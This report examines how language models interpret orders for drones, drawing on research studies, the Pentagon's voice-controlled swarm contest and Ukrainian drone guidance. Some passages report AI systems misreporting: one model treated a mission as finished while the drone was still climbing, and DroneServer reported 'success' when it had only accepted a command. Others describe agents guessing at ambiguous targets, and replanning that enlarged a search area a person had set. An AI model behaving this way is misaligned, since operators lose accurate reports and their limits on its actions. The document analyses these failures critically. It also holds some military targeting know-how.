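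A fixed list limits the actions available to the drones but doesn't determine which ones they take. Nazzari and colleagues repeated the dog search ten times with three real drones in an indoor arena, and the search went the same way every time. When the user then asked the system to keep monitoring the dog and notify its owner, it occasionally assigned two drones to the dog instead of one and sent the third to the owner's villa. The request hadn't specified how many drones should monitor the dog. The demonstration used no perception software, and the system already had the location of everything, so the demonstration tested search planning but not detection.

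A behaviour tree arranges permitted actions into branches with conditions attached. For the lorry, it might have the drone search until a white lorry appears, then follow it, and fly home if the battery runs low. Unlike with a bare list of actions, a person can inspect the whole plan before takeoff, including what the drone will do if something goes wrong. CommandSwarm uses this design for groups of robots. A filter screens each command for safety, a language model writes the tree, and a parser rejects any tree with an action or condition that is not on a whitelist.

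Writing code gives the model the most freedom. *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems* (Crase, Pywell and Rosser, 2025) gives the example of a drone that patrols 100 km of coastline for sharks. A person would have to enter hundreds of waypoints by hand, whereas a language model could generate them from a one-line request. The three Australian defence scientists let GPT-4o and several open models write flight programs directly and run them in a simulator. The orders included flying in a circle with a 100-metre radius and flying one kilometre towards Sydney.

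The models generally managed these tasks, but not always on the first attempt. One simulated drone kept climbing while the model proceeded as if the drone had flown north and finished its mission. Crase and colleagues give no counts, so their trials show that such failures happen but not how often. When told of a failure, the models often corrected their code, so the researchers recommend running each program in simulation before sending it to a real drone. A simulation would catch the continued climb, but it would catch a drone following the wrong lorry only if it contained both lorries and somebody checked which one the drone followed.

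Free-form code also takes time to generate. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a compromise called TypeFly, in which the model writes programs in a very small language made for drones. This cuts the delay to under half a second, about a tenth of the delay with unrestricted code.

All three designs can be used to make a plan once and then carry it out, which works badly if the target is a lorry that may move. PEACE works this way, and its developers call the approach brittle because the system detects that a target has moved only when an action fails. The alternative is to replan in flight, as UAVGENT does. Its language model checks at regular intervals whether the drones' formation still matches the user's order, and issues a correction if it does not. In one simulation, 24 drones were following three cars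 that suddenly split up. Simple control rules divided the drones roughly among the cars, and at the next check the model evened out the groups and tidied the formations without a new order from the user.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a result about how far the drones can drift between checks. Let δ be the error that the user will tolerate, Δt the time between checks, w a bound on disturbances (wind and the target's own movement), and λ the rate at which the controller corrects errors. Let ε be the largest difference between the formation that the model requested and the one that the user wanted. The drones can be sure of staying within the tolerance only if

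ε + (w/λ)(1 − e^(−λΔt)) ≤ δ

Checking more often makes Δt smaller and shrinks the second term towards zero, but it does not change ε. A well-built controller can therefore compensate for wind but not for a misunderstood order. The theorem assumes that ε has some upper bound, and Zhang and colleagues report six simulated scenarios without measuring how large ε is.

Replanning also weakens limits that a person set beforehand. In one of UAVGENT's simulated searches for a missing person, the model's automatic correction enlarged the search region. That would probably help in a rescue, but a limit on area is one of the main ways people keep control of a weapon they cannot supervise. The limit does not work if a model can extend the area when a search seems to be going poorly. A system that replans therefore needs some limits that only a person can change.

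### Malformed output and wrong plans

A translation can fail in two ways, and published results often do not distinguish between them. The output can be malformed, meaning the drone software cannot execute it or does not allow it, or it can be a valid plan that is not what the speaker meant.

CommandSwarm's headline results concern malformed output. Majeed and Majid screened eleven open models on five robot tasks, such as wandering until a target appears and then approaching it. They tested the best three models on 50 further examples, then gave one of the three, Falcon3, extra training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. The parser's acceptance rate for Falcon3 depended heavily on this training and on whether the model saw worked examples along with the command:

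| Worked examples shown | Accepted before extra training | Accepted after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

In 98% of cases, the model produced a tree that had the right structure and used only permitted actions. Majeed and Majid say that acceptance is not enough to show that a tree has the right meaning, so the 98% does not measure how often the model understood the order. They also did not test the safety filter separately, so nobody knows how many dangerous commands it would let through or how many harmless ones it would block.

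Malformed output is the less worrying of the two failures because the validator rejects it and the drone stays where it is. Rejections are annoying and could be serious in an emergency, but they do not send a drone after the wrong vehicle. The list below shows how a typical validator would handle some possible translations of the dispatcher's order.

| What the model produces | Does the validator catch it? |
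| --- | --- |
| A call to a function that does not exist | Yes |
| A search height above the legal limit | Yes |
| A route that crosses the geofence | Yes |
| A search of the wrong road, inside the geofence | No |
| A plan to follow the wrong white lorry | No |
| A plan to follow the right lorry for three hours when the dispatcher wanted ten minutes | Only if someone set a time limit |

The validator misses the wrong road and the wrong lorry because it checks the plan against a set of rules, and the rules don't specify which road or lorry the dispatcher meant. More rules would help with duration but cannot help much with the lorry, since a rule precise enough to pick out the right one would have to state which lorry the dispatcher meant.

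*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) provides the best measurements of valid but wrong plans. In the study, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs for five kinds of civilian mission, including parcel delivery, farm surveys, and finding and tracking a target. Checks covered each program's syntax, the functions it called and whether it appeared to match the request. Programs that passed then flew in a simulator. Of 293 programs, 151 passed the checks, but only 48 of those also flew the mission properly (elsewhere the paper gives 44), so about two thirds of the programs that passed the checks failed in simulation.

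Some of these errors were crude. When the researchers switched off the check on the flown path, delivery drones flew straight into a building in eight of ten runs. Others were subtler. In all ten farm surveys, the drone flew an otherwise good survey but started from the wrong edge of the field.

Feeding the errors back to the model and letting it try again raised the number of successful runs out of 50 from 17 to 44 with o3-mini, and from 21 to 47 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are probably too high, because a run counted as a success when it passed AeroEval's own checks, and a language model did some of the checking. When experts reviewed 15 of the flights, they rejected 12, including three that the model had accepted.

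### Results with clear orders and with vague ones

The strongest models usually carry out clear, routine orders correctly. Ramos Silva and Burke tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on missions such as flying 60 metres north and landing. Eight models had pass rates of at least 90% on six routine missions with one autopilot, and seven did with the other. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers replaced some failures with the results of repeat flights but never replaced a pass.

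However, the drones often failed to hold their position for the time ordered. The simplest mission asked the drone to climb to 20 metres, hold for about ten seconds, and land. All 110 trials passed when the researchers scored only the climb and the landing, but the drone held its position to within two seconds of the requested time in only 26 of them. The holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. A language model has no clock, and in DroneServer it could let time pass only by calling another function, so the length of the hold depended mostly on how fast the model responded. When the score included the hold, the number of models that passed 90% of the routine missions fell from eight to one on the first autopilot and from seven to three on the second.

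A simple remedy is to have ordinary software time the ten seconds, which it can do very accurately. More generally, conventional programs should enforce every parameter they can, instead of leaving it to the model. Ramos Silva and Burke had a server enforce the geofence. In 110 trials, they ordered drones to a point 50 km away, outside the permitted zone. The models declined 48 times and tried to comply 62 times, and the server blocked all 62 attempts. People can also deliberately manipulate a model into issuing harmful commands, which is another reason to enforce limits outside it.

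A plain script with no language model passed every routine and safety mission it flew in the final tests, and it was faster and kept exact time. So a script is better for a task that someone can define in advance. A model is useful when carrying out the order requires finding something out. In one mission, the drone had to fly to the nearest hospital, which the model had to look up on a map, and 37 of 51 trials succeeded. The lorry order is similar but harder, because the lorry moves and isn't on any map.

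In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a drone's camera picture and an instruction such as "go to the white car", and had each model choose every movement. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall success rate, 64.4%, compared with 55% for GPT-5 and 46.2% for Claude Opus 5. When the target was moving and out of sight at the start, GPT-5 did best with 65%. The stronger models recognised the targets, but some took around three seconds per step and lost those that moved. In these failures the models had interpreted the order correctly but did not carry it out, so an estimate of all errors would also have to count misinterpreted orders.

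The wording of an order also matters, though the evidence does not show how much. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) reports that a model built for drone navigation succeeded on 80.6% of single instructions. When the researchers tested pairs of instructions that meant the same thing in different words, the model succeeded on both in only 38.2% of pairs and failed on one or both in the rest. If each wording had worked 80.6% of the time, each would have failed in 19.4% of pairs, and the model would have succeeded on both in at least 61.2%. The paired instructions must therefore have been harder to begin with, which explains part of the gap between 80.6% and 38.2%.

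None of these experiments tested vague orders, as Ramos Silva and Burke say of their own. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports that large commercial models scored roughly 77% to 80% on drone-reasoning questions, but it involved no flying. The most informative study of vagueness is about software maintenance. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old copy of some files, and for each task varied only how clearly the instruction identified its target.

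When the instruction named the target exactly, agents that went ahead acted on a wrong target 9.6% of the time. When it was as vague as "the old one", they did so 75.1% of the time. Increasing the possible damage hardly changed how often they went ahead. The agents asked a clarifying question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the system. The researchers had switched off human approval and used mostly small, cheap models, so the exact figures may not carry over to a frontier model in a drone system. But these agents usually guessed when the target was ambiguous, and two white lorries on a road present the same problem as two old folders on a server.

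### The arithmetic of several parameters

Even a very reliable translation step produces wrong orders fairly often, because an order has several parts and all of them have to be right. Take five order parameters: target, area, duration, number of attacks (or, for a civilian drone, number of passes) and the condition for stopping. Suppose that the model reads each one correctly 98% of the time and that the errors are independent, so that getting one wrong makes the others no likelier to be wrong. The chance that the whole order is correct is

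0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

If a model reads each of an order's five parameters correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole order right about 90% of the time. In fifty orders, about five would be expected to contain at least one mistake (50 × 0.096). For only one order in a thousand to contain a mistake, the model would have to read each parameter correctly 99.98% of the time. The 98% is an assumption, since no published study has measured the accuracy of each parameter in spoken orders to armed drones.

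The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the speech recogniser mishears a place name, the model may get the area, the target and the stopping condition all wrong. When errors cluster like this, fewer orders are misread, but each misread order contains more errors. With a 2% error rate for each parameter, 2% of orders would be misread if the errors always occurred together, and 10% if they never did. Assuming independence gives a figure close to 10%.

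The average can also hide a concentration of errors in vague orders. Suppose that 45 of the fifty orders are clear, and the model reads each of their parameters correctly 99.5% of the time. The other five are vague, and the model reads each of their parameters correctly 84.5% of the time. The average is still 98%, and the expected number of misread orders is about four. But nearly three of those four come from the five vague orders, each of which is more likely than not to be misread. The results of Ji and colleagues suggest that real errors cluster in this way. A vendor who tests mostly clear orders could therefore report excellent accuracy for a system that misreads most vague ones.

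A model can make the same error in order after order, as in the ten farm surveys that all began at the wrong edge. If it misinterprets a particular phrase once, it may do so every time, and so may every copy of the model. This repetition makes the fault easier to find in testing, provided that someone tests the phrase. It also means that asking the same model twice, or giving the order to a second drone with the same software, provides little protection.

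### People misread orders too

Freestone thinks that language itself causes the problem and that better models will not fix it. Programming languages give each expression one meaning and require the programmer to spell out everything the machine needs. Ordinary language evolved among people who sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived one another, and who could leave much unsaid because they shared surroundings and habits. From the 1960s, programmers hoped to instruct computers in plain English, and when this failed they most often blamed ambiguity. Armed forces have the same problem in their own communications, and they use standard vocabularies, fixed formats for orders, and rules about repeating messages back to reduce it.

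Freestone concludes from this that armies should use language models for low-stakes work, such as summarising and translating documents, and keep them out of battlefield decisions and autonomous operations. He also recommends structured formats for instructions where practical, but admits that they remove much of a language model's appeal. If people have to fill in a form for every order, they could send the form straight to the drone without using a language model.

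People misread orders as well. Freestone cites Gettysburg in the American Civil War and the Charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimea, where vague orders led to disaster. If a language model misreads orders no more often than a junior officer does, banning only the model seems odd. Freestone answers that merely matching the human level of risk would be "problematic", partly because people can trust each other's communications because a person who misleads others can be punished or shamed, and a model cannot.

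That reason is weak for honest mistakes, because an officer who misunderstands an order usually had every incentive to get it right. A better reason is that a hundred drones running the same model may all make the same mistake in the same minute. Two officers who receive the same vague order will often interpret it differently, and one may notice the other's mistake. An officer can also radio back to ask which lorry the commander meant, and most would do so before opening fire, whereas the agents that Ji and colleagues tested were hardly more careful when more was at stake.

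It is not clear that Freestone is right to blame ordinary language for most of these failures. The dispatcher who gave no time limit may not have thought of one. A programming language would have required a number, but entering one would not mean the dispatcher had thought it through. The farm surveys started at the wrong edge even though the requirement was clear. So some failures come from ambiguous words, some from people who have not made up their minds, and some from models that get clear instructions wrong. Freestone's argument that ordinary language will never improve applies only to the ambiguous words. Developers can reduce the models' mistakes, and a system that prompts for missing parameters can make people decide on them.

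The comparison with people also lacks data on how often soldiers misread orders. Freestone cites no rate and notes that military miscommunication has attracted little scholarly attention. Without a rate, neither vendors nor critics can show whether a model interprets orders as well as a trained officer does. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by giving officers and models the same orders, some clear and some vague, and comparing each interpretation with what the order's writer meant.

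## Which armed forces have put general-purpose language models into drone command?

The best-documented attempt to command drones through general-purpose language models is American, and it was still at the competition stage in November 2026. It is not publicly known whether any armed force has used such a model to interpret an order in combat.

News about military AI often fails to distinguish between stages of development. A contest shows only what an armed force wants, a prototype shows that someone has built it, and an exercise shows that it has worked at least once, though not under enemy fire. The table shows which stage each of the main cases has reached.

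| Case | How far it has got | Does a language model interpret the orders? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US contest for voice-controlled groups of drones, 2026 | Contest | Yes, in at least some of the bids |
| Voice-operated drones from the firm Primordial, for US Army special operators | Prototype, field-tested according to the company | Not reported |
| Swarm Forge, a US attack on three mock tanks, January 2026 | Exercise | Not reported |
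| DeepSeek's models in China | Research and procurement | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models in software from the arms maker Anduril | Partnership announced in 2024 | No, they help to assess hostile drones |

Troops or contractors flew drones in the second and third cases. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) covers both and mentions no language model in either.

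### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon's $100 million drone swarm contest grew out of a shortage of operators. Ukrainian units fly their drones one at a time, and American commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, had missed a delivery goal the previous August, but even drones delivered on time would have needed someone to direct them. The Navy had been testing groups of robots for more than a decade, but its SWARM trials put only about a dozen boats through very simple manoeuvres, and the manoeuvres in its LOCUST trials were choreographed.

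On 13 January 2026 the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Replicator's successor, within Special Operations Command) offered up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". This software would turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), its acting deputy director, Michael Dodd, said that the result would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, took this remark as a sign that the drones were meant for attack.

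The sponsors planned five phases over six months. Companies could enter only before the first phase, had to be ready for testing within ten days of selection, and dropped out if they failed to complete a phase. The contest started with the translation step in a software-only first phase, and real vehicles came later. According to a Pentagon description that Manson quotes, the later phases would add "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* interprets these phrases as finding targets and attacking them.

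The sponsors also gave bidders sample orders, which Breaking Defense quotes. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which names the vehicles and a standard formation and leaves little to interpret except the spacing. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and await further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This order is much harder to interpret because it does not define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do when one crosses the line. A human subordinate would probably know from an earlier briefing whether to report the intruder, follow it or open fire. An orchestrator has to get the answer from rules set beforehand or by asking the commander. Otherwise the model has to guess, as the maintenance agents in Ji and colleagues' experiments usually did.

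The guidance to bidders required orchestrators to work with intermittent radio links and warned that they might eventually have to run without access to the cloud. Orchestrators also had to give operators a realistic picture of which vehicles they could reach and what the vehicles were doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement makes an operator's mistaken belief in their own control a design fault. DroneServer, the research system that returned "success" when it had only accepted a movement command, would have had trouble meeting it.

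### The companies and their parts

The Pentagon selected a handful of entrants and did not announce them, so most of what the public knows about the bids comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and documents its reporters saw.

OpenAI's role is the best described. Two defence technology firms named it as their AI partner in successful bids, one of which was led by Applied Intuition, an autonomous vehicle company. Applied Intuition's submission uses OpenAI's technology for a "mission control" element that converts the commander's spoken and other instructions into digital ones. This matches the narrow role that Bloomberg's sources had described. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bids used the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would ensure any use of its tools complied with its usage policy.

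The spokesperson's remark raises doubt about whether OpenAI itself limits what the model does. If "open-source technology" means one of OpenAI's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the partner can run the model on its own computers and connect it to any system it chooses. An open-weight model would suit a contest whose software may have to work without the cloud. But the partner's engineers, not OpenAI's, would then control whether the model was used only for translation.

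SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are working on the whole project, according to Manson's sources. Their owner, Elon Musk, signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons and has argued for a ban on offensive ones that select and engage their own targets beyond meaningful human control. Neither company responded to Bloomberg's questions, so it is unclear whether xAI's language model, Grok, would only interpret orders or would also plan missions and help find targets.

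Anthropic also applied to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, but the Pentagon did not select it, and Bloomberg could not establish why. At the time, the company was negotiating over its refusal to let its model, Claude, be used in fully autonomous weapons. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes the proposal based on one unnamed source. Claude would have translated a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinated a fleet of drones, but the proposal did not use AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. Anthropic also wanted a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely.

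Coordinating a fleet is a bigger job than the one OpenAI reportedly accepted, because it includes mission planning. Anthropic nonetheless thought the project stayed within its limits. The swarms might eventually be lethal, the person said, but a human would still be able to monitor the system and stop it if necessary. That argument is reasonable for drones within radio range but much weaker for drones that have lost contact, which the sponsors had told every bidder to expect.

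Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone swarm contest after advancing in it. It notified the government on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, and the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the ethics review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reposted the full story. Several Google employees on the project were disappointed to leave it.

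These explanations could all be true, but they have different implications. A company short of engineers may come back once it has hired some, whereas one that objects to the work presumably will not. Google's other dealings do not settle which explanation applies. In April it agreed to give the Pentagon access to its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google's withdrawal from the contest became public the same day, about eleven weeks after it happened, although the article's headline puts both events on that day. The Next Web distinguishes selling access to a general model from building a specific weapon, but on a classified network that distinction depends largely on what the customer builds.

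### Can the model only translate?

Some defence officials are uneasy about putting chatbots into weapons. Several people told Manson that it would be important to limit generative AI to translation and not let it control how the drones behave. They also worried about a model turning speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop.

The contest makes that hard to arrange. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to give orders in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without clicking through menus or programming behaviours. An effect is a result, such as keeping enemy boats out of a harbour, and an order for one leaves the software to plan the mission. Breaking Defense expects the orchestrator to plan for several types of vehicle at once, and to revise its plans as new information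 comes in without asking the human for instructions.

Officials could still get what they want if the language model only filled in a structured order and conventional software did the planning. But the commander would then have to supply every order parameter, which would bring back something like the menus that Donovan wants to abolish. A workable compromise might let commanders speak freely about formations and routes but require them to enter the limits on force themselves. The sponsors' requirements allow this, since NextGen Defense reports that swarms must stay within clearly defined constraints set by the human operator.

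Donovan also said that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. In the same statement, he said he wanted to integrate effects at greater speed and tempo to overwhelm adversaries. One person can probably understand five boats in formation, but the contest could usefully measure whether one person can understand a large mixed fleet that keeps revising its own plan at a speed chosen to overwhelm an enemy.

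### No published result after ten months

A six-month contest starting at the close of entries would have ended in late July. On 19 November the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that it had "advanced" the Orchestrator programme and would publish the contest's results when it was complete. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which closely follows the announcement, names no winner, finalist or follow-on contract and does not explain the delay. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gives the same account in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), but it worked from the same statement, so its story is not independent confirmation.

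In the announcement, Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL with a senior post in the Pentagon's drone programmes, placed the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". He also said the software would cut operators' workload. These aims are compatible if the software takes over chores such as keeping vehicles in formation, but they conflict if it takes over checking targets, because an operator with less to do may also know less about what is going to happen. Newsroom America's account does not indicate which tasks the contestants' software took over, and it does not mention voice control or language models.

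The missing results matter more than the missing list of prizewinners, because contestants have presumably produced evidence that the research literature lacks on how often a system misinterprets orders that military personnel give to real vehicles. Useful results would include the number of orders, how many were vague, how many the software misinterpreted and how many of those errors the operators noticed.

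Funding may keep the programme going regardless of its results. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, promised immediate follow-on contracts to companies that performed well, so that the forces could field the software at scale. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to The Next Web, which is more than 500 times the prize fund. Congress decides how much of the request to grant, but the prospect of a follow-on contract must have mattered more to most entrants than the prize money.

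### Tests and programmes outside the contest

The Swarm Forge experiment of 8 January shows how much an armed force can automate with no reported use of a language model. In a Pentagon video lasting less than 90 seconds, one "brain" drone led three expendable drones, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator said the leader would "identify what needs to be hit" and the others would attack. The contractor Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

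These accounts differ on how the targets were selected, which matters most for human control. Auterion says a person picked three tanks and the software worked out how to hit them, while the narrator says the leading drone found the targets. Both could be accurate if the operator described the targets and the drone then located them, but that would still give the operator less control than pointing at three particular tanks. Even a demonstration staged for publicity leaves this unclear, so brief announcements about other systems deserve some caution.

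Primordial's claim is closer to the contest's aim, since soldiers gave its drones spoken orders. The company has also demonstrated the drones to reporters, including some from Breaking Defense. However, voice control does not require a general-purpose language model. A speech recogniser with a fixed list of commands can handle "left" or "return", and would be less flexible but easier to test. Drones also do not need a language model to coordinate with one another, and groups of armed drones in Ukraine already do so without one.

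When OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership in December 2024, they said that OpenAI's tools would help Anduril's Lattice network assess drone threats faster and more accurately and give operators information for their decisions, Defense One (2024) reported. This analysis of someone else's drones could affect a decision to fire, but no model would translate a commander's order. Most of the Pentagon's other dealings with AI companies are even further from drone command. OpenAI's first contract with the department, worth $200 million, covered military healthcare, programme data and cyber defence, The Decoder reported. Gemini's deployment to three million Pentagon personnel gives them a chatbot on unclassified systems.

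Reuters reported in late 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had appeared in China's military procurement and in research on drones. The report is good evidence of interest, but a purchase does not show what a model is used for, and a research project may never lead to a system in use. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, so a Chinese military institute can adapt one without the company's permission or knowledge. So can anyone else who downloads one, including armies that could never get a contract with an American AI company.

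European companies are building their own military AI, and The Next Web contrasts their approach with the American one. Its example is an AI submarine from the defence company Helsing, which has a purpose fixed by its design, whereas customers decide how to use a general model on a classified network. One submarine is weak evidence about European companies as a whole, and The Next Web does not describe it as taking orders through a language model. The contrast is still useful because a model has fewer ways to misread an order for a machine built for one task. Neither the Chinese reports nor the European example establishes whether those forces command drones through language models, and the American contest does not show what Israel's forces do.

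### Has a language model interpreted an order for a strike?

Whether a language model has interpreted an order that led to a strike is the most important fact and the hardest for outsiders to check. Such a strike could have happened without anyone announcing the model's role, and the wreckage would show no sign of it. An investigator would need a recording of what the commander said, the instructions the model produced, and a record of what the operator saw before approving them. Armed forces hold all of these and seldom publish them.

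AI companies may not know either. Google cannot see the queries or answers on the classified networks where the Pentagon can now use Gemini, according to The Next Web, and a company that releases an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it. A vendor's statement that its model only translates orders therefore describes a design or an agreement, and is weak evidence of what happens in the field.

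A report that an armed force "used AI" in a strike does not show that a language model interpreted the drone's orders. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents in work ranging from campaign planning to targeting, so a model might have summarised the intelligence or suggested the target while a person typed the coordinates into the drone's software. In that case the model's output could have misled the commander, but the model could not have changed the order after the commander gave it.

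## What does the war in Ukraine show about human control of drones?

News stories from Ukraine use the phrase "AI drone" for three technologies. Machine vision can steer a drone into a target that a pilot has already marked. Coordination software can divide a mission among several drones. Language models can help staff search and summarise what their forces know. Only a language model could interpret a free-form spoken order, but most of the war's lessons about human control come from machine vision.

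As of late 2026, the evidence that machine vision is in use is strong, because both armies fit it to ordinary attack drones in large numbers. The evidence for the use of coordination software is fair. Ukrainian soldiers have described using it in combat, but the only figure for total use comes from the company that makes it. Both countries are building tools that process text, but there is no public evidence that either army has used a language model to assign tasks to drones.

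### How terminal guidance works

The pilot of an FPV drone steers by live video, so the attack usually fails if the radio link is lost. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the link often fails in the last seconds of flight. Hills and buildings can also cut the link as the drone descends. Even a working link may delay the signal by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck hard to hit.

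The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the Ukrainian answer in March 2025 in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, once advised the Ukrainian government, and she interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers. An attack with VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems, goes roughly like this:

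1. The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function and flies the drone towards the enemy.
2. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.
3. The pilot looks for a target on the video, confirms it by eye and locks on.
4. The software takes over the steering and flies towards the marked point. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards thinner armour.
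5. The drone comes within range of the target's jammer, loses the link and completes the attack.

The human decision comes when the pilot locks on to a target, having searched for it, recognised it and chosen it. After that, the software only steers the drone. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, for example, the pilot flips a switch to lock on to a truck. A red square then appears around the truck on the screen, one algorithm tracks it and another flies the drone.

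More can change after lock-on when the target is farther away. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, in which time a soldier might raise his hands or a family's car might pull up beside the truck. ZIR, another Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, can operate by itself for up to three kilometres, which would take nearly two minutes at that speed. A pilot with a working link might see such changes, but once jamming cuts the link, nobody can carry out the legal duty to call off the attack.

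The software is unlikely to detect the mistake either. Russia's Molniya, a cheap plane made of foam and plywood, has a similar homing system. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the system picks out a moving object that contrasts with its background and corrects the drone's course towards it. Such a system does not recognise what the object is, so it cannot detect that a pilot mistook an ambulance for an army truck.

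Most accounts of meaningful human control would probably still accept this kind of weapon. Horowitz and Scharre accept artillery shells, which nobody can recall either, and the time between the pilot's decision and the explosion is often no longer than a shell's flight. Roff and Moyes want the user's information to be accurate when the weapon starts, and the pilot was looking at the target seconds earlier. Both arguments become weaker the longer the drone flies by itself.

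### What the hit rates measure

Bondar's study is the usual source for the claim that terminal guidance makes drones far more effective. Similar claims come from people who make or use The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module. The company's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, gave a figure to Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media when mass production of drones with the module began, and RBC-Ukraine repeated the results of a front-line trial that *Le Monde* had reported.

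| Source and date | Without guidance | With guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS, from pilots, March 2025 | 10–15% for most small FPV missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure |
| CSIS, overall finding, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Litnarovych, from the manufacturer, September 2025 | No figure | Strikes 2–4 times as effective |
| RBC-Ukraine, from a trial, November 2025 | No figure | First ten launches all hit |

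The figures all show an improvement, but they are rough. CSIS summarises the overall improvement as three- or fourfold, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated this. However, a rise in the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% is an improvement of between 3.5 and 8 times. CSIS also says that a target which used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two. That fits the lower end of the starting range, since a force needs about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate (1/0.12) and 1.3 at 75%.

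The gain also depends heavily on the pilot. A hit rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times a highly skilled pilot's 30–50%, so much of the benefit comes from letting beginners fly almost as well as experts. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. A module with a true hit rate of 74% would score ten out of ten in about one in twenty ten-launch trials, so the result of the ten launches is compatible with CSIS's range.

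Nobody has published a controlled comparison. The figures come from interviews, a trial of ten launches, and a seller of the modules. Pilots may save guided drones for targets where they expect jamming, or for large vehicles that are easy to track, and either would distort the comparison. "Success" is also loosely defined, because operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point on a tank.

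A hit rate measures how often drones reach the target the pilot marked, not whether the pilot marked the right one. Better guidance would help a drone destroy a truck even if the pilot had marked it by mistake. Guidance does strengthen human control in one respect, because it makes a drone that loses its link less likely to crash somewhere nobody intended, such as a village.

There is good evidence that people still choose the targets for these modules. CSIS watched a demonstration of the switch and the red square, and DroneXL (2026), reporting in July on another drone that carries the company's module, says a human picks every target at the current level of autonomy. But when Bondar interviewed Azhnyuk, the company was already testing software that finds targets by itself, as one stage of a five-stage plan. By the end of the plan, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and give it a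 point on the map.

### Several drones under one crew

Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes the coordination software with the best-documented combat record. In a typical mission, according to The Decoder, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. A person marks the area to attack and authorises the strike. The drones then work out between them which one will attack and when, and if one fails, the others take over.

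Swarmer's founders told Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* that the software suggests how best to reach a target and a human makes the final decision to strike. They have a commercial reason to say so, but the soldiers' account is similar. Cherevko (2025) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report under the title *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, which could easily give readers a different impression.

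How much a person decides by marking an area depends on what is inside it. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* reports that an anonymous Ukrainian officer told journalists a standard operation hits a Russian trench with small bombs. Someone who draws a line around a trench has more or less chosen the target, because there is little else inside the line. Marking a village with the same software would leave that person with much less control over what is hit.

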